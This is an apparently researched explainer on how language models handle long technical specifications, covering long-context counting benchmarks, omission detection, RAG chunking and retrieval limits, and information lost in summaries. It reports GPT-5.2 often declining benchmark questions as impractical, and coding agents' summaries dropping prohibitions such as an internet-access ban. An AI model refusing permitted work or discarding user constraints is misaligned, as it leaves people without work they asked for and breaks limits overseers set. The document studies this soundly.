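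| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Messages in the spam collection average 57 tokens, so about 130 fit in 8,000 tokens and about 2,100 in 128,000. The decline therefore covers roughly the same range of item counts as the one in the multi-instance study.

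To find out which step failed, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each text. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant items and tallying them rather than in classifying them. Oolong is therefore a somewhat pessimistic guide to specification reviews, because a script can count a model's labels perfectly, although it will miss any item the model never labelled.

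Some of the low scores came from models that gave no answer. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, which tests retrieval of one poem among several similar ones, but it often declined to answer Oolong's questions, calling them impractical. With 256,000 tokens of input it attempted 32 per cent of them and got 52.8 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent right. A refusal is arguably better for an engineer than a wrong answer, because it is easier to notice. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room while reasoning on 45 per cent of the questions at that length, although the input filled only a quarter of its window.

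The second part, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the correct answers come from counts that fans made by hand. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on one episode (about 55,000 tokens) and 36.5 on three episodes.

GPT-5 did worse with a search tool than when it read the transcripts directly, even though searching could let it skip long stretches that do not affect the answer. It scored 16.2 points lower on one episode and 17.7 points lower on two. The tool found individual lines of dialogue by matching words, and GPT-5 could also run code, with a limit of five steps. This was a simple agent, and five searches are few for counting dozens of events, but the result suggests that a search that works well for one fact can miss much of what a complete count needs.

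### Have newer models solved it?

One later result seems to show that a model can do both, but it comes from a very different test. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, an open-weight model, scored 86.6 per cent on Oolong without any aid, almost twice GPT-5's score at 128,000 tokens. The original test asked 400 questions at each length, drawn from eight collections of texts. Wang used the first 20 questions from a single collection, with inputs between 1,000 and 65,000 tokens, and ran them once.

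Those inputs may all have been near the short end. Each constructed text in Oolong has 25 questions, so the first 20 could easily concern the same text. One answer that Wang prints counts four items in one category and three in another. This is consistent with a 1,000-token text from this collection, which would hold about 25 items in six categories, or about four per category. Short inputs probably explain the high result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.6 and 90.9 at 8,000 tokens in the original, so 86.6 on short texts would be unremarkable. Lenient scoring does not explain it, because Wang describes a harsher formula, in which an error of one earns 25 per cent instead of 75.

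Other scores vary with the choice of questions in the same way. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports 59.2 per cent for GPT-5 on 199 questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The average input was 629,000 tokens, but eight of the 13 lengths were 128,000 tokens or less, which is why the score is higher than the original's at 128,000. In *TrajLong* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.2 under that paper's own protocol, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 55.3 in the original. A smaller model of the same generation is unlikely to be that much better, so the set-up must account for much of the difference.

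The most useful recent comparison is from Pham and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 Oolong-synth questions at 128,000 tokens. Reading the text directly, it scored 64 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for GPT-5 in the original study. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but some progress since GPT-5 is likely. Agent software raised the score to between 70 and 86 per cent. The same model did far better on MRCR with inputs two to four times as long, so it was still better at finding one passage than at examining all of them, though the gap had narrowed. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) likewise described RULER, an older test made up largely of retrieval tasks, as mostly solved by the leading models and Oolong-synth as unsolved, with a model reading alone starting to do worse at around 40,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra is a generation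 newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and may do better.

### Noticing what is absent

Reviewers also look for requirements missing from a specification. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, less than one module of the example. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

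| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

An ordinary program can easily compare two files line by line. The models also found this fairly easy when lines had been added rather than deleted. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on software changes. The comparison with deletions is a little unfair because lines from a novel stand out in code, but the gap in scores is large.

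In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues removed between none and half of the lines, and the models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. The researchers suggest that this is because heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row. Once a model has found the start of such a gap, it can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still there. When the deletions are single lines scattered through the text, it has to find each gap separately. A nearly finished specification with one requirement missing resembles this harder case.

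They attribute the difficulty to how attention works. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no key there for a query to match. The attention weights go instead to whatever text is present, perhaps a similar line nearby. To find even one deletion, the model has to look for a counterpart to every line of the original and recognise when the best match is not good enough.

To test the idea, the researchers marked each deletion with "<missing line>". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on software changes from 35.7 to 64.9. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a marker that shows where to look would help any reader. The scores above 95 on number sequences, where the neighbouring numbers in a regular sequence reveal the gap, also show that attention does not make the task impossible.

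These models are old, but newer work finds the same weakness elsewhere. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a model rated a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across eight setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models on pictures of objects with an essential part removed. Nine recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reported the part as not visible in 40 to 70 per cent of the pictures, compared with 98 per cent for people. Models may similarly overlook a missing valve or connection when an engineer asks them to check a diagram.

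### Looking for gaps in a specification

AbsenceBench supplies the complete original, but a specification with a gap usually has no complete version to compare it with. Suppose the example includes a requirement for when the pump controller must enter the safe state, but none for what allows it to leave. Every sentence in the document may be correct, and the question "Is anything missing?" gives a search or an attention query nothing to match.

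A more specific question gives the model something to look for. The model could first list every state that a component can enter, then look for the requirement that governs the exit from each one. Fox and colleagues found that restructuring the task in this way helped a model find omissions in medical notes, while rewording the open question did not. When the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note, it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete notes, but it flagged only 36.9 per cent of those with omissions.

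The transcript at least contained the missing facts. For a specification, the list has to come from somewhere else, such as an industry standard, the customer's contract or an earlier product. A model can draft one from its general knowledge of pumps and safety systems, but the draft may also have gaps, and a second model may not notice them. When researchers altered lists in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as removed ones.

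## What do chunking and retrieval leave out?

An engineer can tell a model to go through a specification requirement by requirement, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model receives only a few passages instead of the whole document. Software chooses those passages in several steps, and later steps usually cannot restore what an earlier one dropped.

Telecom standards illustrate the problem. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. These specifications fill thousands of pages per release, and their clauses cite one another instead of repeating content, so the answer to a question is often spread over several places. *Chat3GPP* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple RAG system for these documents, and later developers have used the system as a baseline.

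### From the file to the index

The first step, parsing, turns the file into text. Chat3GPP's parser removes the table of contents, references and annexes, and skips all tables and images. Huang and colleagues considered the removed sections irrelevant to their purpose, but standards often put binding material in annexes. In the example specification, this parser would keep the pump requirement in Module 31 but drop the table in Module 9 that contains the time limit, so no later search could find the limit.

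In *Application of Large Language Models for the Extraction of Information*, Dai, Ischebeck and colleagues (2025) describe a RAG system they built at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland for the documentation of two particle accelerators. During testing, they found that it lacked important facts, such as naming schemes and the locations of electronics racks. Much of this information was in spreadsheets, schematics and databases that their software could not process. They added some of the missing information by creating extra text files.

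Diagrams are especially hard to retrieve. Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, tested retrieval on 60 company documents, a third of them piping and instrumentation diagrams. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. Their best method scored 0.644 overall but 0.106 on the diagrams, although they caution that the small number of diagrams limited the achievable score.

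The software then cuts the text into chunks of 500 tokens, which gives 480 chunks for the example specification, or 12 per module. If every requirement had exactly the average length of 200 tokens, every second boundary inside a module would cut a requirement in half. This would affect 6 of the 30 requirements in each module, or 240 of the 1,200 in total. In Module 31, for example, requirement 12 would stay whole but requirement 13 would be split. One half of a split requirement might contain a condition and the other the obligation that depends on it, and a search could return either half without the other.

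Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that a sentence cut in one is whole in the next. The evidence for this is mixed, but overlap seems to help mainly when chunks are cut without regard to sentence and paragraph ends. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found no measurable benefit. A separate study by Chroma found that, with a small embedding model and fixed 250-token chunks, an overlap of 125 tokens raised recall from 77.1 to 82.4 per cent. When the software cut at paragraph and sentence ends where it could, the same overlap made almost no difference (78.5 against 78.7).

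Chunking also separates text from its context. For example, the heading that shows which controller "The controller must respond within 200 ms" refers to may be several chunks earlier. Chat3GPP addresses this by splitting each document at its subheadings and attaching the full path of headings to each segment. It also cuts long text into pieces of about 1,250 characters.

### From a question to a ranking

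An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, which in Chat3GPP has 1,024 numbers. When a question arrives, the same model converts that too. The software then ranks the chunks by cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c, each with d numbers, the formula is:

cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_d c_d) / (|q| × |c|)

Here |q| is the length of the vector q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) scores 0.

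The formula measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, which is only a rough guide to whether the chunk is needed. A time limit for a different pump may resemble the question more closely than the right table does, since the table might contain little except numbers.

Single vectors also have a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out. Suppose that for every possible set of k chunks out of n there should be some question that ranks exactly those k first, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the right and wrong chunks. Different sets then need question vectors that are at least 2γ apart, and only so many such vectors fit into a space of d dimensions. This gives

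d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k chunks. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the example's 480 chunks and a k of 20 require at least 34 dimensions. Even the worst case, k = 240, requires only 138. The theorem therefore poses little threat to a search within one specification, though it matters more for a library of millions of chunks.

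Real embedding models fall well short of what the theorem allows. In a test called LIMIT, the documents list things people like, and the questions take the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right answers. The small version has 46 documents, and 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers. Yet the best embedding model found fewer than 60 per cent of the right documents in its first two results, and no model found them all in its first 20. With 50,000 documents, the models struggled to find 20 per cent of the right ones in their first 100 results.

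Keyword search did far better on LIMIT, where BM25, the standard method, was nearly perfect. BM25 gives a chunk a higher score the more often it contains the question's words, especially words that are rare elsewhere, and adjusts for the chunk's length. But when the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for one of the embedding models. Specifications suit keyword search in one respect, because their writers are supposed to use each defined term consistently. But an engineer who asks about "overheating" may still miss a requirement that mentions only a relay and 85 °C.

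A system can also store a separate vector for each token. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that such multi-vector methods can distinguish more sets of documents than single vectors can, but their storage grows with the number of tokens. Without compression, the example would need about 240,000 vectors instead of 480.

Most of the telecom systems combine the two kinds of search. Chat3GPP takes the best 1,000 chunks from each, merges the two rankings and keeps the top 100. A second model then reranks these chunks by processing the question together with each one. This is more accurate than comparing vectors made separately, but too slow for a large collection. Reranking can move the pump requirement from 90th place to first, but it can't recover a chunk that fell outside the top 100.

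### The cut-off

Finally, the software passes the top k chunks to the model and discards the rest. Chat3GPP passes five, or about 1,000 words. Another system might pass 20.

In the example, 20 chunks of 500 tokens are 10,000 tokens, or about 4 per cent of the specification. If no chunk crosses a module boundary, they come from at most 20 of the 40 modules, so the model receives nothing from at least half of them. Even if each chunk came from a different module, the model would receive only 40 complete requirements and parts of 20 others. Fifty chunks of 200 tokens could reach every module, but they would still be about 4 per cent of the text.

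Better ranking cannot fix this. If a request depends on R chunks and R is larger than k, the share of them that reaches the model is at most k/R. The question about the pump's time limit might depend on three chunks, so all of them could fit. A request for every requirement with a time limit might depend on 60, and at most a third could fit. "Review everything" depends on all 480, so even a perfect ranking would choose the best 20 and leave out 460 that are also relevant. That request also has no subject to match, so the highest scores might go to passages that happen to discuss reviews.

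Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, put the point formally. The exact answer to a request to find all matching items is the union of the answers from every chunk:

answer(q) = answer(q, c₁) ∪ answer(q, c₂) ∪ … ∪ answer(q, c_M)

Top-k retrieval keeps only k of the M chunks in this formula, and later reasoning cannot make up for the missing terms. For specifications, even the union of all M chunks may be incomplete, because a contradiction between Modules 9 and 31 does not appear in either chunk alone.

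An answer based on retrieved chunks may not look incomplete. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) includes questions about extremes, such as which item in a collection has the highest value. If an engineer asks for the shortest time limit in a specification, a model given 20 chunks can correctly name the shortest one among them, but nothing in its answer shows whether a shorter one exists elsewhere.

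Benchmarks have tended to hide the problem. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) says that existing datasets focus on questions for which only a few paragraphs matter. A high score on such a dataset is good evidence that a system can look up a time limit, but weak evidence that it can review a specification. GPT-5's poor counts on Oolong when it used a search tool fit this pattern.

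Raising k helps, but the model then has to process more text. With k = 240 it would receive half of the example, and with k = 480 the method would become full-text analysis with the chunks in a different order. Some models also give worse answers when they receive more passages. Bennani found that the answer quality of a small 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral dropped beyond about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text, which is only five of the example's chunks. The leading models of late 2026 can probably handle far more.

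### Does better chunking help?

Since the cut-off limits how much text gets through, it matters whether the chunks are well made. Researchers disagree about how much.

*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) makes the strongest case for careful chunking. The researchers compared 36 chunking methods in six subjects with five embedding models. A language model judged how well the top five chunks supported a reference answer. The researchers then calculated nDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant chunks near the top. Overlapping groups of two paragraphs scored highest, at 0.459, while chunks of a fixed number of characters scored 0.244. The best method ranked a fully relevant chunk first for 24 per cent of questions, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the fixed-length chunks.

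However, those fixed chunks were only 100 characters long, or about 25 tokens. An average requirement in the example is eight times that length. The judge gave full marks only to a chunk that completely supported the answer, which part of a sentence can rarely do. The comparison therefore shows that very small chunks work badly, but not that paragraphs beat fixed chunks of ordinary size. Even with paragraph groups, retrieval found no fully relevant chunk for 41 per cent of the questions, many of which needed information from several places.

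In *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic baseline of 512 tokens. They compared eight methods, including some that split text by meaning and some that have a language model write an introduction for each chunk. The methods that needed more computation rarely did consistently better than simple ones. Adding the document's title to each chunk took little computation and was competitive.

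Their results also show that retrieval can get worse when a company puts all its specifications into one index. With one embedding model and fixed chunks, the share of relevant documents among the first 100 results fell from 82.7 per cent in a collection of 10,000 documents to 57.1 per cent in one of a million. On a second collection, the decline was much smaller, from 98.8 to 94.7 per cent.

Dai and colleagues found no clear gain from paragraphs either. Two experts wrote 100 questions about their collection of 1,271 pages. Retrieval worked better with chunks of 800 characters, or roughly 150 tokens, than with chunks of 1,600 or 2,000 characters. Giving the model each paragraph with its neighbours made its answers slightly less accurate. But each question was linked to a file, not to a passage, so the retrieval scores are weak evidence of whether the software found the right part of a long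 document.

When Dai and colleagues gave the model five chunks of 1,600 characters, it sometimes ignored the question or summarised passages out of context. They traced this to Ollama's default limit of 2,048 tokens rather than to chunking. The software had cut off some of the text that the search had found. The same limit had also truncated Willison's code.

Chroma measured retrieval token by token. A language model wrote 472 questions about five collections of text and marked the excerpts that answered them. Recall is the share of marked tokens that the search returned, and precision is the share of returned tokens that were marked. The table gives averages when the search retrieved five chunks per question with OpenAI's larger embedding model.

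| How the text was split | Maximum chunk (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens | 800 | 400 | 87.9% | 1.4% |
| Fixed number of tokens | 400 | none | 89.2% | 2.7% |
| Fixed number of tokens | 200 | none | 87.0% | 5.2% |
| At paragraph and sentence ends where possible | 400 | none | 89.5% | 3.6% |
| At paragraph and sentence ends where possible | 200 | none | 88.1% | 7.0% |
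| By similarity of meaning | 400 | none | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| At boundaries chosen by GPT-4o | not set | none | 91.9% | 3.9% |

Recall hardly varied, but precision did. Five 200-token chunks contained about as much of the relevant text as five 800-token chunks, in a quarter of the space. A system could use the space saved to retrieve more chunks. In one set of Chroma's results, retrieving ten chunks instead of five raised recall from 88.5 to 92.8 per cent for 200-token chunks split at sentence ends.

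These figures probably overstate recall on a specification. Chroma discarded every question whose embedding was too different from that of any of its marked excerpts, which removed many of the hardest cases for similarity search. It also instructed the model to avoid compound questions.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the baseline and from what each study counted as a success. When chunks are a few hundred tokens long, the chunking method makes a modest difference to finding one passage. Taiwo and Yusoff suggest that the best method also depends on the task. Splitting their oil and gas documents at headings ranked the first relevant chunk higher than any other method did, but it had the lowest F1 for the first five results (0.152, against 0.184 for the best method). It was therefore worse at collecting all the relevant chunks, which matters more for a review.

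### References that similarity search misses

Chunking by headings keeps a clause whole but leaves out the clauses it depends on. *MM-Telco* (2025), a set of telecom tests for language models, distinguishes several kinds of reference in 3GPP documents. Some point to a clause in the same document, some point to a clause in another document, and others name a whole specification but not the relevant part.

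Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSpecs*, built a system that follows such references. It divides 2,137 specifications into clauses and labels each with its specification, clause number, version and date. It then answers a question as follows:

1. A language model drafts a hypothetical answer, and the system searches for clauses that resemble it. The draft may be wrong, but it usually contains more of the right vocabulary than the question.
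2. Fixed text patterns pick out citations in the clauses found, such as "See clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214".
3. The system looks up each cited clause by its number, without any similarity search. If that clause cites others, it looks those up too, to a set depth.
4. It ranks the cited clauses by their relevance to the question and adds the best ones to the model's context.

To test the lookup separately, the researchers took 903 references from ten specifications and kept those that a language model rated as helpful for understanding the citing text, with experts checking the ratings. With five chunks each, Chat3GPP, which uses similarity search, retrieved 23 per cent of the helpful references, and DeepSpecs retrieved 71 per cent.

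The effect on answers was smaller. On 573 questions from practitioners' forums and teaching material, a model judged each answer against one that GPT-4o had written without retrieved text. GPT-4o won 62.5 per cent of these comparisons when given Chat3GPP's chunks and 68.1 per cent when given those of DeepSpecs. GPT-4.1 won 93.7 and 95.4 per cent, but it also won 87.2 per cent with no retrieved text, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of retrieval system. These standards are public and were probably in the models' training data. A model has no such knowledge of a company's private specification, so a missed reference there would probably do more harm.

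DeepSpecs also compares each clause with its previous version line by line and stores every addition, deletion and modification. A second database holds 997 approved change requests, the documents in which engineers explain why a change is needed. A search can therefore find a record of a requirement that is no longer in the current version.

On 350 questions about the reasons for changes, GPT-4o won 77.0 per cent of comparisons when it used DeepSpecs and 59.3 per cent when it used Chat3GPP. A language model generated the questions from approved change requests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. DeepSpecs could search those requests, but Chat3GPP presumably could not, because it was designed for the specifications alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from access to the change requests.

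### Searching by section

Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TelcoAI*, took a different approach. Their system divides a document at its section headings and splits a section further only if it is too long. A search first finds small subsections, then adds the larger sections that contain them. A language model also breaks a complicated question into as many as three simpler ones and suggests follow-up questions. For each chunk, the system calculates

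score = α × cosine similarity + (1 − α) × keyword score

with α set to 0.5, so that both kinds of search count equally. It takes the 40 best chunks, removes those from the wrong release or specification, and passes the top five to the model. During parsing, a language model describes each table and diagram in words so that a text search can find it.

The researchers added these features one at a time and tested each version on 41 expert-written questions. They measured recall as the share of claims in the expert's answer that also appeared in the system's answer.

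| System | Recall |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.63 |
| + chunks that follow sections | 0.72 |
| + expanded questions | 0.74 |
| + larger sections around each match | 0.75 |
| + keyword search | 0.78 |
| + reranking | 0.79 |
| + filter by release and specification | 0.82 |
| + diagrams and tables (complete system) | 0.87 |

Chat3GPP scored 0.75 with the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Section-based chunks brought the largest gain, followed by diagrams and tables, which supports the view that careless parsing makes answers worse. With 41 questions, gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance, and the size of each gain also depends on the order in which the researchers added the features. The complete system took 11.8 seconds per question, compared with 6.8 for plain retrieval.

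The section-based chunks helped more here than better chunking did in most of the general studies. One likely reason is that 3GPP documents have a strict hierarchy of numbered headings, so a section boundary reliably marks a change of subject. Manvattira and colleagues warn that their method also depends on consistent clause numbers and can fail on unusual references.

In the example, a system like DeepSpecs could follow the pump requirement's reference to the table in Module 9. It might still miss the definition of "safe state" in Module 2, because writers normally use defined terms without citing their definitions. The lookup also works in only one direction. An engineer who wants to change the table needs to know which requirements cite it, but following references out of Module 9 would not lead to Module 31.

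## What do summaries of long documents leave out?

A summary can draw on every module but keeps only a little of each, whereas retrieval gives the model a few passages word for word and nothing from the rest. An overview of the example specification might mention the pump controller but leave out the requirement that it enter the safe state within a set time.

### Three ways to summarise a long text

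The simplest way to summarise a long document is to put all of it in the context and ask for a summary in one pass. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted only about 8,000 tokens, far too few for a book, so developers had models work through books in parts. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two usual ways of doing this. Researchers still use both. For example, *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses them with chunks of 2,048 tokens.

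In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, then repeatedly merges groups of summaries until one remains. In incremental updating, the model goes through the chunks in order and keeps a single running summary. It adds what seems important from each chunk and compresses the summary whenever it exceeds a set length.

Merging requires the model to summarise each chunk without the text before it, so in the example it would condense Module 31 without the definition of "safe state" in Module 2. A running summary might still contain that definition, but only if none of the updates in between had dropped it.

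Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 recent books in two ways, by merging summaries of each book's sections and by updating a single summary section by section. They paid four proofreaders to mark everything they found confusing. The proofreaders marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, which were less coherent but more detailed. The most common problem was mentioning a person or thing without explaining who or what it was. Because the proofreaders worked without the books, they could notice a character who appeared without an introduction but not one who was missing altogether. Similarly, an engineer who reads only the summary of a specification can notice an unexplained term but not a requirement that was left out.

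### How much fits in a summary

A 4,000-token summary of the 240,000-token example has one token for every 60 in the original. That allows 100 tokens per module. Each requirement, which took 200 tokens in the original, gets about three, barely enough for its number.

At 20 tokens each, enough for a subject, a verb and a limit, the summary could hold 200 of the 1,200 requirements if it contained nothing else. However good the model was, it would have to leave out the other 1,000. Including them all at that length would take 24,000 tokens. The model could also write that several modules set time limits for controllers, which would cover dozens of requirements without stating any of them.

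In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this limit. They assume that the summariser must finish before it knows the next question. For any set of possible questions and any tolerated error rate, the minimum summary size is the length of the shortest message that would let someone who has never seen the document answer any question in the set. This length is called one-way communication complexity. It is tiny if the only possible question is whether the specification covers pumps, but much larger if an engineer may ask for any of the time limits.

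Real summaries can lose much more information than they have to. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's summarising service a context with 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. Answers based on the summary were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a data structure designed to test set membership, made far fewer errors. Some of the loss was avoidable, though better prose might not have prevented it.

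In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude condense 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000. Using only the summary, the model correctly answered 40 per cent of the questions about them and said that it lacked the information for all the rest. When it had the full text, it answered every question correctly, even with 7,000 facts in its context, so the summary caused the loss. Forty per cent seems surprisingly high for a summary with only 1.5 characters per fact, but the questions may have favoured facts that were easy to group together.

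### How losses multiply

If each stage of summarising keeps 90 per cent of the requirements, 81 per cent remain after two stages (0.9 × 0.9). Merging the 40 module summaries in groups of up to four would take three more stages, producing 10 summaries, then three, then one. Including the first summary, that makes four stages, after which 66 per cent of the requirements would remain.

In a running summary, the loss depends on where a requirement appears in the document. Material from Module 1 goes through 39 updates after it is first summarised, while material from Module 40 goes through none. If each update kept 99 per cent of the Module 1 material, 68 per cent would remain at the end. If each kept 90 per cent, less than 2 per cent would remain. This is a problem for a specification because the definitions that every other module relies on are near the front.

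*ConCise* (2026) explains the decline with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which means that rewriting a text cannot restore information about the original that the text has already lost. Its remedy is to add new conclusions to the end and never recompress the old ones, but then the text grows with every round.

Real losses are less regular than this calculation. Zahn and Chana put 20 unusual project rules into a long simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the default three, and had the model condense it three times. 91 per cent of the rules remained after the first round, 62 per cent after the second and 46 per cent after the third, so each round kept between 68 and 91 per cent of the remaining rules. The overall compression also rose from 9 to 31 times, so repeated rewriting was not the only cause of the losses. The model's later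 output was still confident, but it broke the rules that had been lost. Zahn and Chana propose storing facts in a database instead, so the result suits their argument.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar decline in programming agents, which summarise their own work when the context fills up. The agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents were instructed to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The later averages may come mostly from the models that summarised most often, so they may exaggerate the effect of repeated summarising.

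The same researchers examined 269 instructions that real users gave a programming agent. The next summary left out 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions. Specifications also contain many prohibitions, but a model may treat those in a document it is summarising differently from instructions addressed to it.

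Merging can also introduce errors. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a finding by Ou and Lapata that merging can amplify invented content, and adopts their remedy of bringing relevant source text back in. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a similar remedy can help small open-weight models solve maths problems in stages. When each later stage received only the previous stage's output, Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent of one set in four stages. It solved 55.5 per cent when every stage also received the original problem, and 79.5 per cent in a single call.

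The wording of one instruction made a large difference. When a stage had to list a problem's quantities and what the problem asked for, Gemma lost 36.5 points compared with a version in which every stage received the original. When the instruction added "every relationship stated between them", it lost 7.0. These problems are short, so the length of the source cannot explain the loss. A summary of a specification could fail in the same way if it listed a time limit but not the operating mode in which the limit applies.

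### What 12 models left out of legal cases

The most detailed evidence on long documents comes from law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a US website, publishes court documents with summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each summary. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 cases from the site, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. A case can include dozens of documents that refer to one another, so it is closer to a specification than a novel is.

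The models had to summarise each case and received a checklist of 26 items to cover where they applied, such as the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. Another model then extracted the details for each item from the generated summary and the expert's, and compared them. Precision and recall are relative to the expert's summary, and a partial match could earn half credit.

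Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score, with a precision of 66.6 per cent and a recall of 55.3 per cent, so it left out almost half of what the experts had reported, even though the prompt told it what to look for. Nine other models had higher precision than recall. The two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had the highest recall, at 59.3 and 58.1 per cent.

The table compares the shortest and longest cases for some of the models.

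| Summaries by | Context window (tokens) | Recall, 32,000-token cases | Recall, 512,000-token cases | Words, 32,000-token cases | Words, 512,000-token cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | – | – | – | 470 | 1,339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 63.6% | 47.9% | 405 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 64.6% | 50.7% | 543 | 536 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 57.5% | 39.8% | 584 | 767 |
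| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 62.6% | 50.7% | 960 | 840 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 63.3% | 41.9% | 614 | 779 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 50.2% | 24.1% | 273 | 268 |

Only the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1, which have million-token windows, could fit the longest cases in full. For the other models, the researchers cut text from the end of each document until the case fitted. The three million-token models still lost 14 to 18 points.

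One reason may be the length of the summaries. The experts wrote almost three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro added only 155 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash added none. A 560-word summary can hardly contain everything in a 1,339-word one. Precision stayed about the same or rose on longer cases.

Dou and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between the length of the commercial models' summaries and their overall score. But the score also drops when a summary includes details the expert left out or differs in style, so shorter summaries may still have lower recall.

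The models did best on details that appear in every legal case. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but between 0 and 0.12 on its three worst items, all about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these scores are imprecise. Settlement terms usually appear once, near the end of the documents, while the names of the parties recur throughout. Many requirements in technical specifications also appear only once.

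### Filling in a checklist instead

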